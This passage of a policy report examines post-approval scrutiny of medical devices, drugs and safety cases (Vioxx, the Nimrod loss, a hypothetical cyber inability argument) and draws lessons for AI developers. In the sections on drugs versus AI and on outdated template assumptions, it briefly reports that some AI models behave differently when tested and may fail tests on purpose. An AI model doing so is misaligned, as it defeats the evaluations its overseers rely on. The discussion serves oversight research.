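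In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued over a pacemaker that had failed and left her needing emergency surgery. The pacemaker had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which the Court noted took an average of 20 hours of review, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. The Court allowed her claims to proceed, reasoning that the FDA had considered mainly whether the device was equivalent to an earlier one and had not set specific safety requirements for its design.

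*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that had burst in a patient's heart artery. The device had gone through premarket approval, so the FDA had reviewed its design and labelling in detail, and the manufacturer needed permission to make changes affecting safety. The US Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that federal law barred the patient's claims that the device was unsafe or badly designed.

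| | *Lohr* | *Riegel* |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Pacemaker | Balloon catheter |
| Route to market | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
| Can patients sue over the design under state law? | Yes | Generally not |

The Court argued in *Riegel* that a jury sees the patient a device has harmed but not the patients it has helped. A jury might therefore punish a company for a design that prevents more deaths than it causes, even though FDA experts had already weighed the benefits and harms. This is a good reason to respect the FDA's judgement on the evidence it had at the time. It is less convincing when the evidence of danger appears only after approval, as it often did in the recall studies described earlier.

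Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements, for example by making the device differently from the approved design. The FDA can also still demand reports and withdraw approval. But *Riegel* removes one independent check on the devices that could do the most harm, because they passed the stricter review.

The EU Code has no similar effect on lawsuits, since it only helps companies show regulators that they comply with the AI Act. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, came closer. It proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and early versions would have given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. Under such a law, a court might never examine a flaw that the certifier had missed. A safer version would end the protection when the developer changed the model or learned of a serious new danger.

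### Which of Harrington's conditions AI developers meet

The largest AI developers probably meet the condition about lasting long enough, since most are likely to deal with the AI Office for years, but their models change much faster. A company's record can show that it reports incidents promptly and tells the truth about its tests, which is useful when it releases its next model, but the record is much weaker evidence that the new model is safe. Harrington's model also concerns firms that choose to break the rules, and the promise of fewer inspections can't motivate a company to avoid a flaw it doesn't know about.

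The threat of stricter treatment is real but vague. The Commission can restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but its FAQ sets no threshold like two rejected lots in five. Signatories can't tell how many late incident reports would lose them the Commission's "increased trust", or how they could regain it. A published rule would strengthen the incentive to comply and make it harder for officials to overlook problems at a company they like. But it would have to leave room for judgement, because one serious incident can matter more than ten late reports.

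Detection is the weakest condition. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). These should reveal some violations, but only those that an employee or customer notices and is willing to report. Nobody knows what share the Office would miss. In the worked example, missing half of violations was enough to make breaking the rules cheaper than following them, even for firms under strict inspection.

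## What happens to scrutiny after a drug is approved?

Drug regulators have far more experience than AI companies with what happens after a product passes its safety tests. In the United States, a company must convince the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Many more people then take the drug than took it in trials, and for about a third of new drugs, a risk found after approval leads to a prominent FDA warning or, occasionally, a withdrawal.

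Safety monitoring after approval has been weak at times, but usually not because a particular drug had a good record. For ten years, Congress let the FDA spend drug companies' fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring them afterwards. Companies also often finish promised follow-up trials late. There is less evidence that doctors and patients gradually stop reporting side effects.

### Why approval leaves risks unknown

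MDedge reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) points out that trials often leave out pregnant women, the very young, the elderly, and people who have other illnesses or take several medicines. Many of these people may take the drug once it is on sale.

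By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 3,000 of them could have that reaction.

A harm that is common even without the drug can be even harder to spot. Suppose that, without the drug, five in every 1,000 patients would have a heart attack during the trial. A drug that raised the risk by half would add two or three more, which could easily be chance. If the extra heart attacks begin only after 18 months of treatment, a six-month trial will miss them.

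### How often new risks come to light

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (abstract reproduced in katheride, *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*). They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, public safety communications from the FDA, and new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval.

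These figures reflect what the system later found as well as what the original review missed. A drug with no later event might be safe, or nobody might have looked hard enough. In *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017), Downing said the analysis couldn't show whether the "right number" of events was coming to light. He thought linking medical records, insurance claims and other large datasets might reveal some events sooner.

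Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline for a decision had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs. Reviewers may have rushed, or difficult drugs may have taken longer to review. Speed alone doesn't seem to be the problem, because drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as others, though some of those were probably easy cases.

More recent studies give higher figures, partly because they count more kinds of event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers cancer drugs approved on early evidence. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers drugs for rare diseases.

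| Drugs studied | Time followed | Share with a later safety event | Events counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 new drugs, approved 2001–2010 | Median 11.7 years | 32% | Safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings, FDA safety communications |
| 52 new cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | At least 4 years | 69% | The same, plus other new warnings and precautions |
| Drugs for rare diseases, approved 1999–2018 | Median 6.7 years | 69% | Safety-related label changes of any kind, and suspensions |

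If Mooghali and colleagues had counted only the kinds of event that Downing's team did, at most 12 of their 52 drugs (23%) would have qualified. Their figure therefore doesn't show that newer drugs are more dangerous.

Their study also offers some evidence that people find more safety problems when they are required to look for them. The FDA required confirmatory studies of all these drugs, and for 13 it specified that the studies include safety analyses. Twelve of those 13 drugs later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. But the FDA may have asked for the analyses because it already had doubts about those drugs, and 13 drugs is a small sample.

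Some risks emerge only years after approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal within 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings in that research came after more than seven years.

### Fees for review but not for follow-up

In the late 1980s, the FDA took a median of 29 months to decide on a new drug. The agency said it couldn't afford enough reviewers, and both companies and patients were unhappy with the delay. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions (Congressional Research Service, *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, 2008). By 1997, the FDA was supposed to finish 90% of standard reviews within a year and 90% of priority reviews within six months.

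The FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing applications, and the new deadlines also applied to work done before approval. Taxpayers still paid for safety monitoring after approval. As a safeguard, Congress let the FDA collect fees only if public funding for drug review, and for the agency as a whole, kept up with inflation. Funding for safety monitoring in particular had no similar protection.

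In 2002, Congress let the FDA spend fees on monitoring as well, but only for drugs approved after October 1 of that year, and only for their first three years. This allowed the agency to double the number of staff who monitored side effects. But in Downing and colleagues' study, more than half of the drugs that had a safety event had their first one after their first three years.

Congress removed the time limit in 2007 and added $225 million in fees for drug safety over five years. That January, the FDA had proposed a smaller increase of $29.3 million a year (FDA's *PDUFA Fact Sheet*). Companies still pay these fees, under a law that expires in September 2027 (BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026)).

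The three-year limit applied equally to drugs with worrying records and drugs with clean ones, so complacency about individual drugs can't explain it. AI companies could make the same mistake without trusting any particular model too much if they gave their evaluators a budget and a deadline for each release but no funding for the following year. The history of the fees is weaker evidence about how to fix the problem. The FDA hired more safety staff after 2002, but that doesn't show how many more dangers they found.

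### Promised trials that come late

Under accelerated approval, the FDA provisionally lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. In the meantime, patients take a drug that may not work and may have serious side effects.

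Companies often finish the confirmatory trials required after accelerated approval late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete trials, and 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 had trials that were between five and nearly 12 years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

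Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, examined approvals from 2012 to mid-2021. Eglovitch (2023), in *Study*, reports that more than half of the follow-up trials missed their deadlines and that companies faced few consequences. Even a trial that meets its deadline can take years. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* notes that the deadline for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021, was nine years away.

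Follow-up trials are delayed partly because approval itself makes them harder to carry out, even if everyone involved still wants them done. Before approval, joining a trial may be a patient's only chance of getting the drug. Afterwards, a doctor can prescribe it, so fewer patients will accept the risk of being in the group that doesn't receive it.

The company also earns money from the drug while it waits. The FDA approved eteplirsen, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, in 2016. Patients lack a protein, and important FDA staff thought a drug would need to restore it to at least 10% of the normal level to be likely to help. In trials, eteplirsen restored it to less than 1%. Its maker, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirming a benefit but still sells the drug, according to Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*.

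### What changed after the 2022 reform

In late 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report on the trial's progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA can withdraw a drug faster if the trial fails.

Starting confirmatory trials early should speed up full approval. In FDA data on cancer drugs, companies whose trials were already running at accelerated approval took an average of three years to win full approval, compared with 4.9 years for those that started later (Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*). *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* also links an early start to faster completion. But companies that start early may have better drugs or be better organised, so forcing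 the others to start early might save less time than these averages suggest.

Withdrawals have become faster too. Companies have contested only three, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. The two before the reform took 11 and 30 months, and the one under the new procedure took seven. The FDA also withdrew 25 accelerated approvals for cancer uses between 2021 and early 2026, compared with six from 1999 to 2021. Some of those withdrawals came before Congress acted, so the new law can't fully explain the increase.

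Dardouri and DiStefano found in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* that 24 confirmatory requirements were overdue by January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, seven were over a year late, and the worst was almost five years late. The total isn't directly comparable with the inspector general's 35, because the inspector general counted approvals with at least one late trial, while Dardouri and DiStefano counted individual requirements.

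Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers 344 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2024. Of these, 189 had become full approvals, 45 had been withdrawn and 110 were unresolved. Most of the 110 were less than five years old.

The FDA can still make exceptions. In September 2025, it approved a drug for Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 people in the United States. The company didn't have to begin enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial until early 2026, and it had hoped to pay for the trial with money the approval would bring in. A strict rule might have kept the drug from patients who had few other options.

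The FDA has also resisted one check on its discretion. In a later review, the HHS inspector general had concerns about how the FDA had handled three of 24 drugs, and recommended that the agency define when its new accelerated approval council must advise on a drug. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation in May 2026, although the FDA had not acted on it.

A finished trial doesn't always settle whether a drug stays on the market. Obeticholic acid, a liver drug, got accelerated approval in 2016. Its confirmatory trials failed to show a benefit, and in 2024 the FDA refused full approval but let the drug stay on the market while considering more data. The company withdrew it in 2025 at the FDA's request, after more safety problems appeared.

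### Do reports of side effects fade?

Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to regulators. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber described how UK reports about a group of anti-inflammatory painkillers rose until about the end of a drug's second year on the market and then fell. Many later writers treated this "Weber effect" as a general rule. If they were right, a few years with few reports would be weak evidence that a drug was safe, because people might have stopped reporting side effects.

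Weber himself had a less alarming explanation. He thought the decline came from fewer reports of mild reactions, while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. British guidelines at the time also asked doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for two years, so reports may have fallen because that period ended rather than because doctors had come to trust the drugs.

Hoffman and colleagues looked for the effect in 334,984 American reports about 62 drugs approved from 2006 to 2010. Reports typically rose for about three quarters and then stayed level for the rest of the first four years. Forty-two of the drugs had enough data to test for a trend from the end of the second year to the end of the fourth. Reports fell significantly for only six of them and rose significantly for 14.

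This is good evidence against a general rule, but the researchers didn't know how many people took each drug. If use of a drug doubled while reports stayed level, each user would be half as likely to report a problem. They mention another study that accounted for use and also didn't find the effect. They also included only drugs with at least 1,000 reports, which leaves out drugs that people had largely ignored. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., a company that analyses such reports and so had an interest in showing that they are reliable.

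Newer European evidence is mixed. *Diverging Safety Signals* compares three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease, and finds the pattern for only one, nusinersen. Some patients may have switched from nusinersen to a newer drug, which would have reduced reports even if everyone was just as alert. An AI company that received fewer complaints about an older model would have the same difficulty interpreting the drop, unless it also tracked how many people still used the model.

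### Vioxx and the people who approved it

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, after about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials. In November 2000, a trial of 8,000 patients found five times as many heart attacks among those taking a high dose of Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that Vioxx was safe and that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them.

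The FDA added information about heart risks to the Vioxx label in April 2002. In September 2004, a trial that did have a placebo group found that the drug increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes after about 18 months of use. Merck took it off the market.

That November, the FDA scientist David Graham told a Senate committee that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. This range assumes that the risks in Merck's trials applied to patients generally. His own team's study of a health insurer's records led to a lower estimate of nearly 28,000.

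Graham blamed the way the FDA was organised. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, and the drug safety office, where he worked, had no power of its own. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004), he called this an "inherent conflict of interest", because reviewers who have declared a drug safe will be reluctant to admit they were wrong. He also described a meeting eight days before the withdrawal at which the director of the office that had approved Vioxx asked why he had even thought of studying heart attacks. The director thought the FDA had nothing more to do because it had already changed the label.

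If Graham's account is accurate, this is a clear case of an earlier decision discouraging later checks. But Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the office he was criticising, told the committee that the FDA had helped to fund Graham's study and had insisted that Merck's long-term trials monitor heart risks. One of those trials finally showed the danger. FDA scientists had questioned Graham's statistical methods and thought that his evidence didn't justify telling patients never to take the high dose.

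Both witnesses were defending their own work. Kweder's reply shows that the FDA hadn't stopped checking Vioxx, but it doesn't fully answer Graham's complaint, which was mainly about who had the power to act on the evidence. A separate office would have had the same inconclusive data in 2001, but it might have restricted the high dose while the trials continued because it had no earlier decision to defend. It would also have known the drug less well than its reviewers did, and might have been too quick to restrict a useful medicine.

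On November 5, about two weeks before Graham testified, the FDA had announced a five-step plan to strengthen drug safety. It said it would commission the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, to study the whole drug safety system, and would let staff who disagreed with a decision take their case to a panel of people who hadn't been directly involved. The panel would have 30 days to advise the head of the FDA's drug centre. This gave dissenters a fairer hearing without giving the safety office any power to act. The 2007 law that removed the limit on fees also expanded the FDA's authority over drug safety (Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)*), including new requirements on studies and label changes after approval.

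### Systems that plan for declining attention

European regulators concentrate their checks on a drug's early years. A new drug's leaflet carries a black triangle, normally for five years, to encourage patients and doctors to report any suspected side effect. The first authorisation also lasts five years. The company must then apply for renewal, and regulators reassess the drug's benefits and risks. After one renewal, the authorisation usually becomes permanent.

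Companies must also send regulators regular safety reports, at intervals that normally lengthen with time:

| Time on the market | Interval between reports | Reports due |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | Six months | 4 |
| Years 3 and 4 | One year | 2 |
| Years 5 to 10 | Three years | 2 |

Under this rule, reports become less frequent as a drug ages, regardless of results, although regulators can ask for more frequent reports if they are worried. The timing is open to question because, in Downing and colleagues' American study, the typical first safety event came 4.2 years after approval, just after a European company would have sent its sixth report. The next would not be due until year seven. Companies must still report serious suspected reactions as they learn of them, so some monitoring continues between these reports.

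It is hard to tell how much the black triangle helps. Weber found the pattern one would expect if Britain's early version of the scheme had encouraged doctors to report more for two years, but he wasn't testing the scheme. If it did have that effect, most of the extra reports were about mild reactions.

A system called Sentinel makes the FDA less dependent on voluntary reports. The 2007 law required the agency to build a system for actively finding problems, and Sentinel lets it analyse insurance claims and medical records covering millions of patients. These records show how many people took a drug as well as how many became ill, so the FDA can compare rates between drugs. Graham's team took nearly three years to carry out its Vioxx study with one insurer. Because Sentinel is permanent, researchers don't have to set up access to the data for every new question.

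Active surveillance can correct a false alarm as well as find a hidden danger. The FDA approved the anticoagulant dabigatran in October 2010, and by the end of 2012 the drug had received 20,980 adverse event reports, more than all but two of the drugs that Hoffman and colleagues studied. Many were about bleeding. But when the FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new patients on dabigatran with new patients on warfarin, an older drug, it found no sign that dabigatran caused more bleeding. Doctors may have reported bleeding more often because dabigatran was new.

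### Where drugs and AI models differ

A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, so ten years of evidence about it all concerns one product. Doctors may give the drug to new kinds of patient, much as developers may connect an AI model to new tools. But a developer can also retrain the model, which changes the product that was evaluated. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, whereas a drug can't detect a clinical trial and work better during it.

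Models are also replaced much sooner than drugs. By November 2026, Fable 5 had two successors. If it took 4.2 years to find a model's hidden flaws, most users would have switched to newer models long before then. The European schedule would have to be far shorter to be useful for AI, or be based on the number of uses instead of years. But flaws can persist in a model's successors if they share its training data or safeguards.

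AI developers can record how people use a model on their own servers, without having to wait for doctors to report problems as drug regulators often do. But these logs only show what the model wrote, so if it gives someone bad medical advice, the developer may never learn that the person became ill. Drug regulators can connect a prescription with a later hospital visit, while AI developers seldom have anything similar. Developers also don't have logs when other people run a model whose weights are public.

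Approving a drug makes it harder to test, because patients who can now get the drug have to be persuaded to accept a placebo. Releasing an AI model doesn't create this problem, since evaluators can run new tests on it while millions of people are using it. An AI company that promises further tests after release therefore has less excuse than a drug company for finishing them late.

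## Do safety cases stay open to challenge once accepted?

A safety case records why people think a system is safe enough, so anyone with access to it can later check whether those reasons still hold. Britain has used safety cases in its most dangerous industries for decades, with mixed results. They make failed assumptions easier to notice, but only if someone rechecks them. In one notorious failure, the people writing an aircraft's safety case were already convinced that the aircraft was safe because of its long service record.

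### How a safety case works

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains the parts of a safety case and applies them to AI. The team came from GovAI and the UK's AISI.

A *claim* is a statement about the system, for example that a model can't help an amateur attack a power station. This claim is too broad to test directly, so the developer uses an *argument* to connect it to narrower claims. The argument may split the claim into parts or substitute something testable, such as the model's score on a set of hacking puzzles. *Evidence*, such as test results or expert opinion, supports the narrowest claims.

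Every step also depends on assumptions. Splitting a claim into parts works only if the list of parts is complete, and the puzzles are useful only if they resemble real attacks. A *defeater* is a reason a step might fail. For example, commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose puzzles that the model is bad at. Goemans and colleagues want developers to list defeaters in the safety case so that they can plan for them. Staff can also use these defeaters to decide what to watch for after release.

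### An argument that a model can't help hackers

The template covers an inability argument, an argument that a model couldn't cause a certain harm even without safeguards. Suppose a developer wants to make this argument for Wren, a small hypothetical model.

The developer first separates known kinds of cyberattack from new ones. For known attacks, it looks for the easiest way Wren could contribute to serious harm, because a model that can't help with the easiest attack probably can't help with harder ones. It settles on helping a technical person with no hacking expertise find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It then chooses 100 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system.

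In trials, people like this solve 10 puzzles alone and 22 with Wren's help. Apprentice hackers solve 40 without it. The developer sets a limit of 30 to leave a safety margin and concludes that Wren can't turn an amateur into an apprentice.

| Step in the argument | Evidence for Wren | Later event that would break the step |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen attack is the easiest serious one | Advice from security experts | A new attack that needs less skill |
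| The puzzles predict success in real attacks | Trials with people of known skill | People who fail the puzzles carry out real attacks with Wren |
| The tests covered the ways people can use Wren | Trials with Wren as a chatbot and as an agent | New tools, such as software that lets Wren work unattended for days |
| The testers got the best out of Wren | Records of the methods they tried | Better prompting takes the score above 30 |
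| The released model is the one they tested | Version records | Further training |
| The developer can deal with new kinds of attack | Monitoring, a plan for revising the case and a plan for taking Wren offline | An attack that does its damage before anyone notices |

Small changes can together invalidate a safety case even if none would alone. Suppose new agent software alone would raise the score from 22 to 27, and better prompting alone would raise it from 22 to 26. A developer that considered each change separately would keep the safety case both times. But if the gains add up, the true score is now 31, which is over the limit. The developer would discover this only by rerunning the test with everything that attackers now have.

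Confidence in the argument can also fall without any step clearly failing. The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could use probabilities instead. If the developer is 95% sure of each of the six steps, and the steps are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 74%. If its confidence in each step falls to 90% over a year, that chance drops to 53%. If a step failed, Wren might still be harmless, but the argument would no longer be a good reason to think so.

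The template's weakest part is its claim about new kinds of attack, which is also the part that matters most after release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the template supports this claim directly with evidence, without arguing why that evidence is enough. A reader can see that the developer monitors for new attacks but not how good the monitoring has to be. If the developer has published Wren's weights, the plan for taking the model offline is also useless, so the developer has to look much further ahead in the original case.

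The template's assumptions have quickly become outdated. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be able to fail a test on purpose. Many models can now recognise tests, so a developer would have to check whether each new model can fail them on purpose. Anthropic couldn't have made an inability argument for a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview.

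### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot air duct.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which was supposed to find such dangers. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence completed it in March 2005, 18 months before the crash. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

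The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave's summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says this assumption "fatally undermined" the safety case and turned it into a paperwork exercise. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which tells today's engineers how to avoid the same mistakes, describes what went wrong in detail:

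| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fires protected the area | The area had no such system |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, there was a leak about once a fortnight |

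If the leak figure was meant to apply to a whole aircraft, 26 leaks a year would have required 26 million flying hours, or nearly 3,000 Nimrods flying continuously. A mechanic could have seen that the figure was wrong. But few of the people who flew and maintained Nimrods knew that the safety case existed, and the complete version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft had changed. Engineers fitted the duct in about 1969, an extra air conditioning system that used it in about 1979, and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. From the late 1990s, the RAF also flew the aircraft more intensively. Much of the record therefore came from aircraft without the combination of equipment that caused the fire. The record also included fuel leaks from the 1970s onwards and, in November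 2004, while the safety case was still being written, a ruptured hot air duct on another Nimrod.

Complacency was one of several causes. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the duct hazard, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately hid from its customer how much it had left unfinished. The ministry's team later rated the duct hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry was also reorganising and trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the same review, concludes that the ageing fleet needed more vigilance while the ministry's safety system was getting weaker.

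The belief that the Nimrod was safe undermined a new check that had gone ahead on schedule, whereas a good record normally leads people to make fewer checks. The resulting document could reassure later reviewers. For instance, its false claim about fire suppression gave readers a reason not to worry about a fire.

### Does arguing for safety create bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in the method itself. She says that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), and that reviewers do the same. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised them in a 2014 mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*.

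The Nimrod fits this objection well. An engineer asked to show that it was safe would quickly find 30 years of successful flights, while one asked how it might catch fire would be more likely to start with the leaks. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also notes that Leveson's criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's.

Supporters of safety cases accept some of the criticism. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) calls the risk of confirmation bias credible, but says some other criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found the bias extremely difficult or even impossible to avoid.

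Others think good reviewers can correct this bias. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* points out that a company may choose its own argument, but the regulator still examines it. This is reassuring only if the reviewers do their job, and QinetiQ didn't. In the 2014 discussion, Ladkin asked why the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same bias. The failures of the Boeing 737 MAX have since made his question less persuasive. Squair suggested treating a safety case as a scientific hypothesis that others should try to disprove with independent methods and evidence. He would trust a safety case more if its writers had argued that the system was *unsafe*.

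Leveson also argued that the industries with the best safety records, such as civil aviation, rely on detailed rules instead of safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority disagrees about aviation, saying that manufacturers, maintenance companies and airlines each make a separate safety argument. Comparing industries can't settle whether rules or safety cases work better, because the industries differ in too many other ways.

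An experiment could provide better evidence. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at the University of York, asked in the same discussion how far someone can "prime" reviewers to believe that a system is probably safe, and how this changes the quality of their reviews. Researchers could give two groups the same flawed safety case and tell only one group that the system had run for ten years without an accident. If that group found fewer flaws, a clean record would be making reviewers less critical. In 2020, Habli and colleagues still found very little research of any kind on whether safety cases improve safety.

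### How established industries reopen accepted cases

In 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry led to Britain's offshore safety case rules of 1992. Cullen wrote that a safety case should be "part of a continuing dialogue" between the operator and the regulator rather than a one-off exercise.

British rules now schedule that dialogue. Offshore operators must thoroughly review an accepted safety case at least every five years, or sooner if the regulator tells them to. Nuclear site licences require operators to carry out a periodic safety review, usually every ten years. These reviews are due even if nobody suspects a problem.

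Setting a review date ensures that people will look at a safety case again, but they may not look critically. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, was itself a fresh examination of an old aircraft. Lord Cullen found a similar weakness when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. They checked whether a company was following its accepted safety case but seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

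Reviewers also need enough time and expertise. In 2014, Leveson wrote that Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations, and the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. She thought safety cases in the United States would lead to no real oversight. By these standards, the 100 staff that the EU Code's lead drafters wanted for the AI Office would be generous for so few companies, although each company may have many models and change them often.

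Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that people would focus on managing risks instead of assuming safety. Under his proposal, the regulator would own one short document for each aircraft type, and flight and maintenance crews would help keep it up to date. The Ministry of Defence rejected the new name, according to Feakins and colleagues. The name probably matters less than involving the crews, who would have known about the duct and the leaks.

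### Connecting claims to live data

A dynamic safety case goes further than periodic review by linking claims to measurements that update while the system is in use. Wren's developer could rerun the hacking puzzles every month with the best new prompts and tools, and reopen the case if the score reached 27. The developer could also count how often its monitors detected people using Wren to plan attacks. These measurements would alert the developer when an assumption failed, without anyone rereading the document.

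This would have helped with only some of the Nimrod's problems. If someone had connected the claim about leaks to maintenance records, the first few leaks would have shown that the estimate was far too low. But nobody would have thought to collect data on whether the fire suppression system existed, so someone would have had to inspect the aircraft to discover that it didn't.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes practical obstacles to keeping safety cases up to date. Live data can overwhelm the people who have to assess it. Arguments are hard to update automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and there are no common standards or reliable tools for updating them this way.

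False alarms would add to the work. If a safety case had 50 indicators, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month would be 64%. Staff who had investigated a dozen of them might stop taking the next one seriously, like the reviewers who began to skim Heron's alerts. A few indicators for the assumptions most likely to fail would probably work better than one for every claim.

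### What AI developers and the UK government have adopted

AISI made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since produced sketches and templates and helped write the hacking template. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an early example but doesn't claim that a similar case would be good enough, even for near-term systems.

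According to Feakins and colleagues, work on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to release a model. Traditional safety cases start during design and continue until the system is retired, so they can influence how engineers build it. When an AI safety case starts with the finished model, the argument tends to be that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this to declaring an aircraft safe because it didn't crash during tests.

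Some developers plan to revisit their safety cases, but the commitments can be loose. Under one company's framework, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* praises the idea but asks what would make an update necessary. The company promises to update the framework at least once a year but sets no schedule for updating the safety cases. Anthropic's regular risk reports are closer to the offshore model.

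Researchers have also paid less attention to what happens after acceptance. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed unsolved problems from planning to risk reduction. They left out monitoring and review to keep the project manageable, but may add them later.

Researchers disagree about whether a safety case requires continued checking. Bowen and colleagues, who studied how companies report safety evaluations, wrote that under a British military standard from 1997, evaluators need to confirm only one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reject this reading, arguing that checking military equipment until it is retired is a basic principle of safety engineering. They may be right about the principle, but the Nimrod's safety case shows that it can have little effect on what people do.

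### Preventing neglect or revealing it

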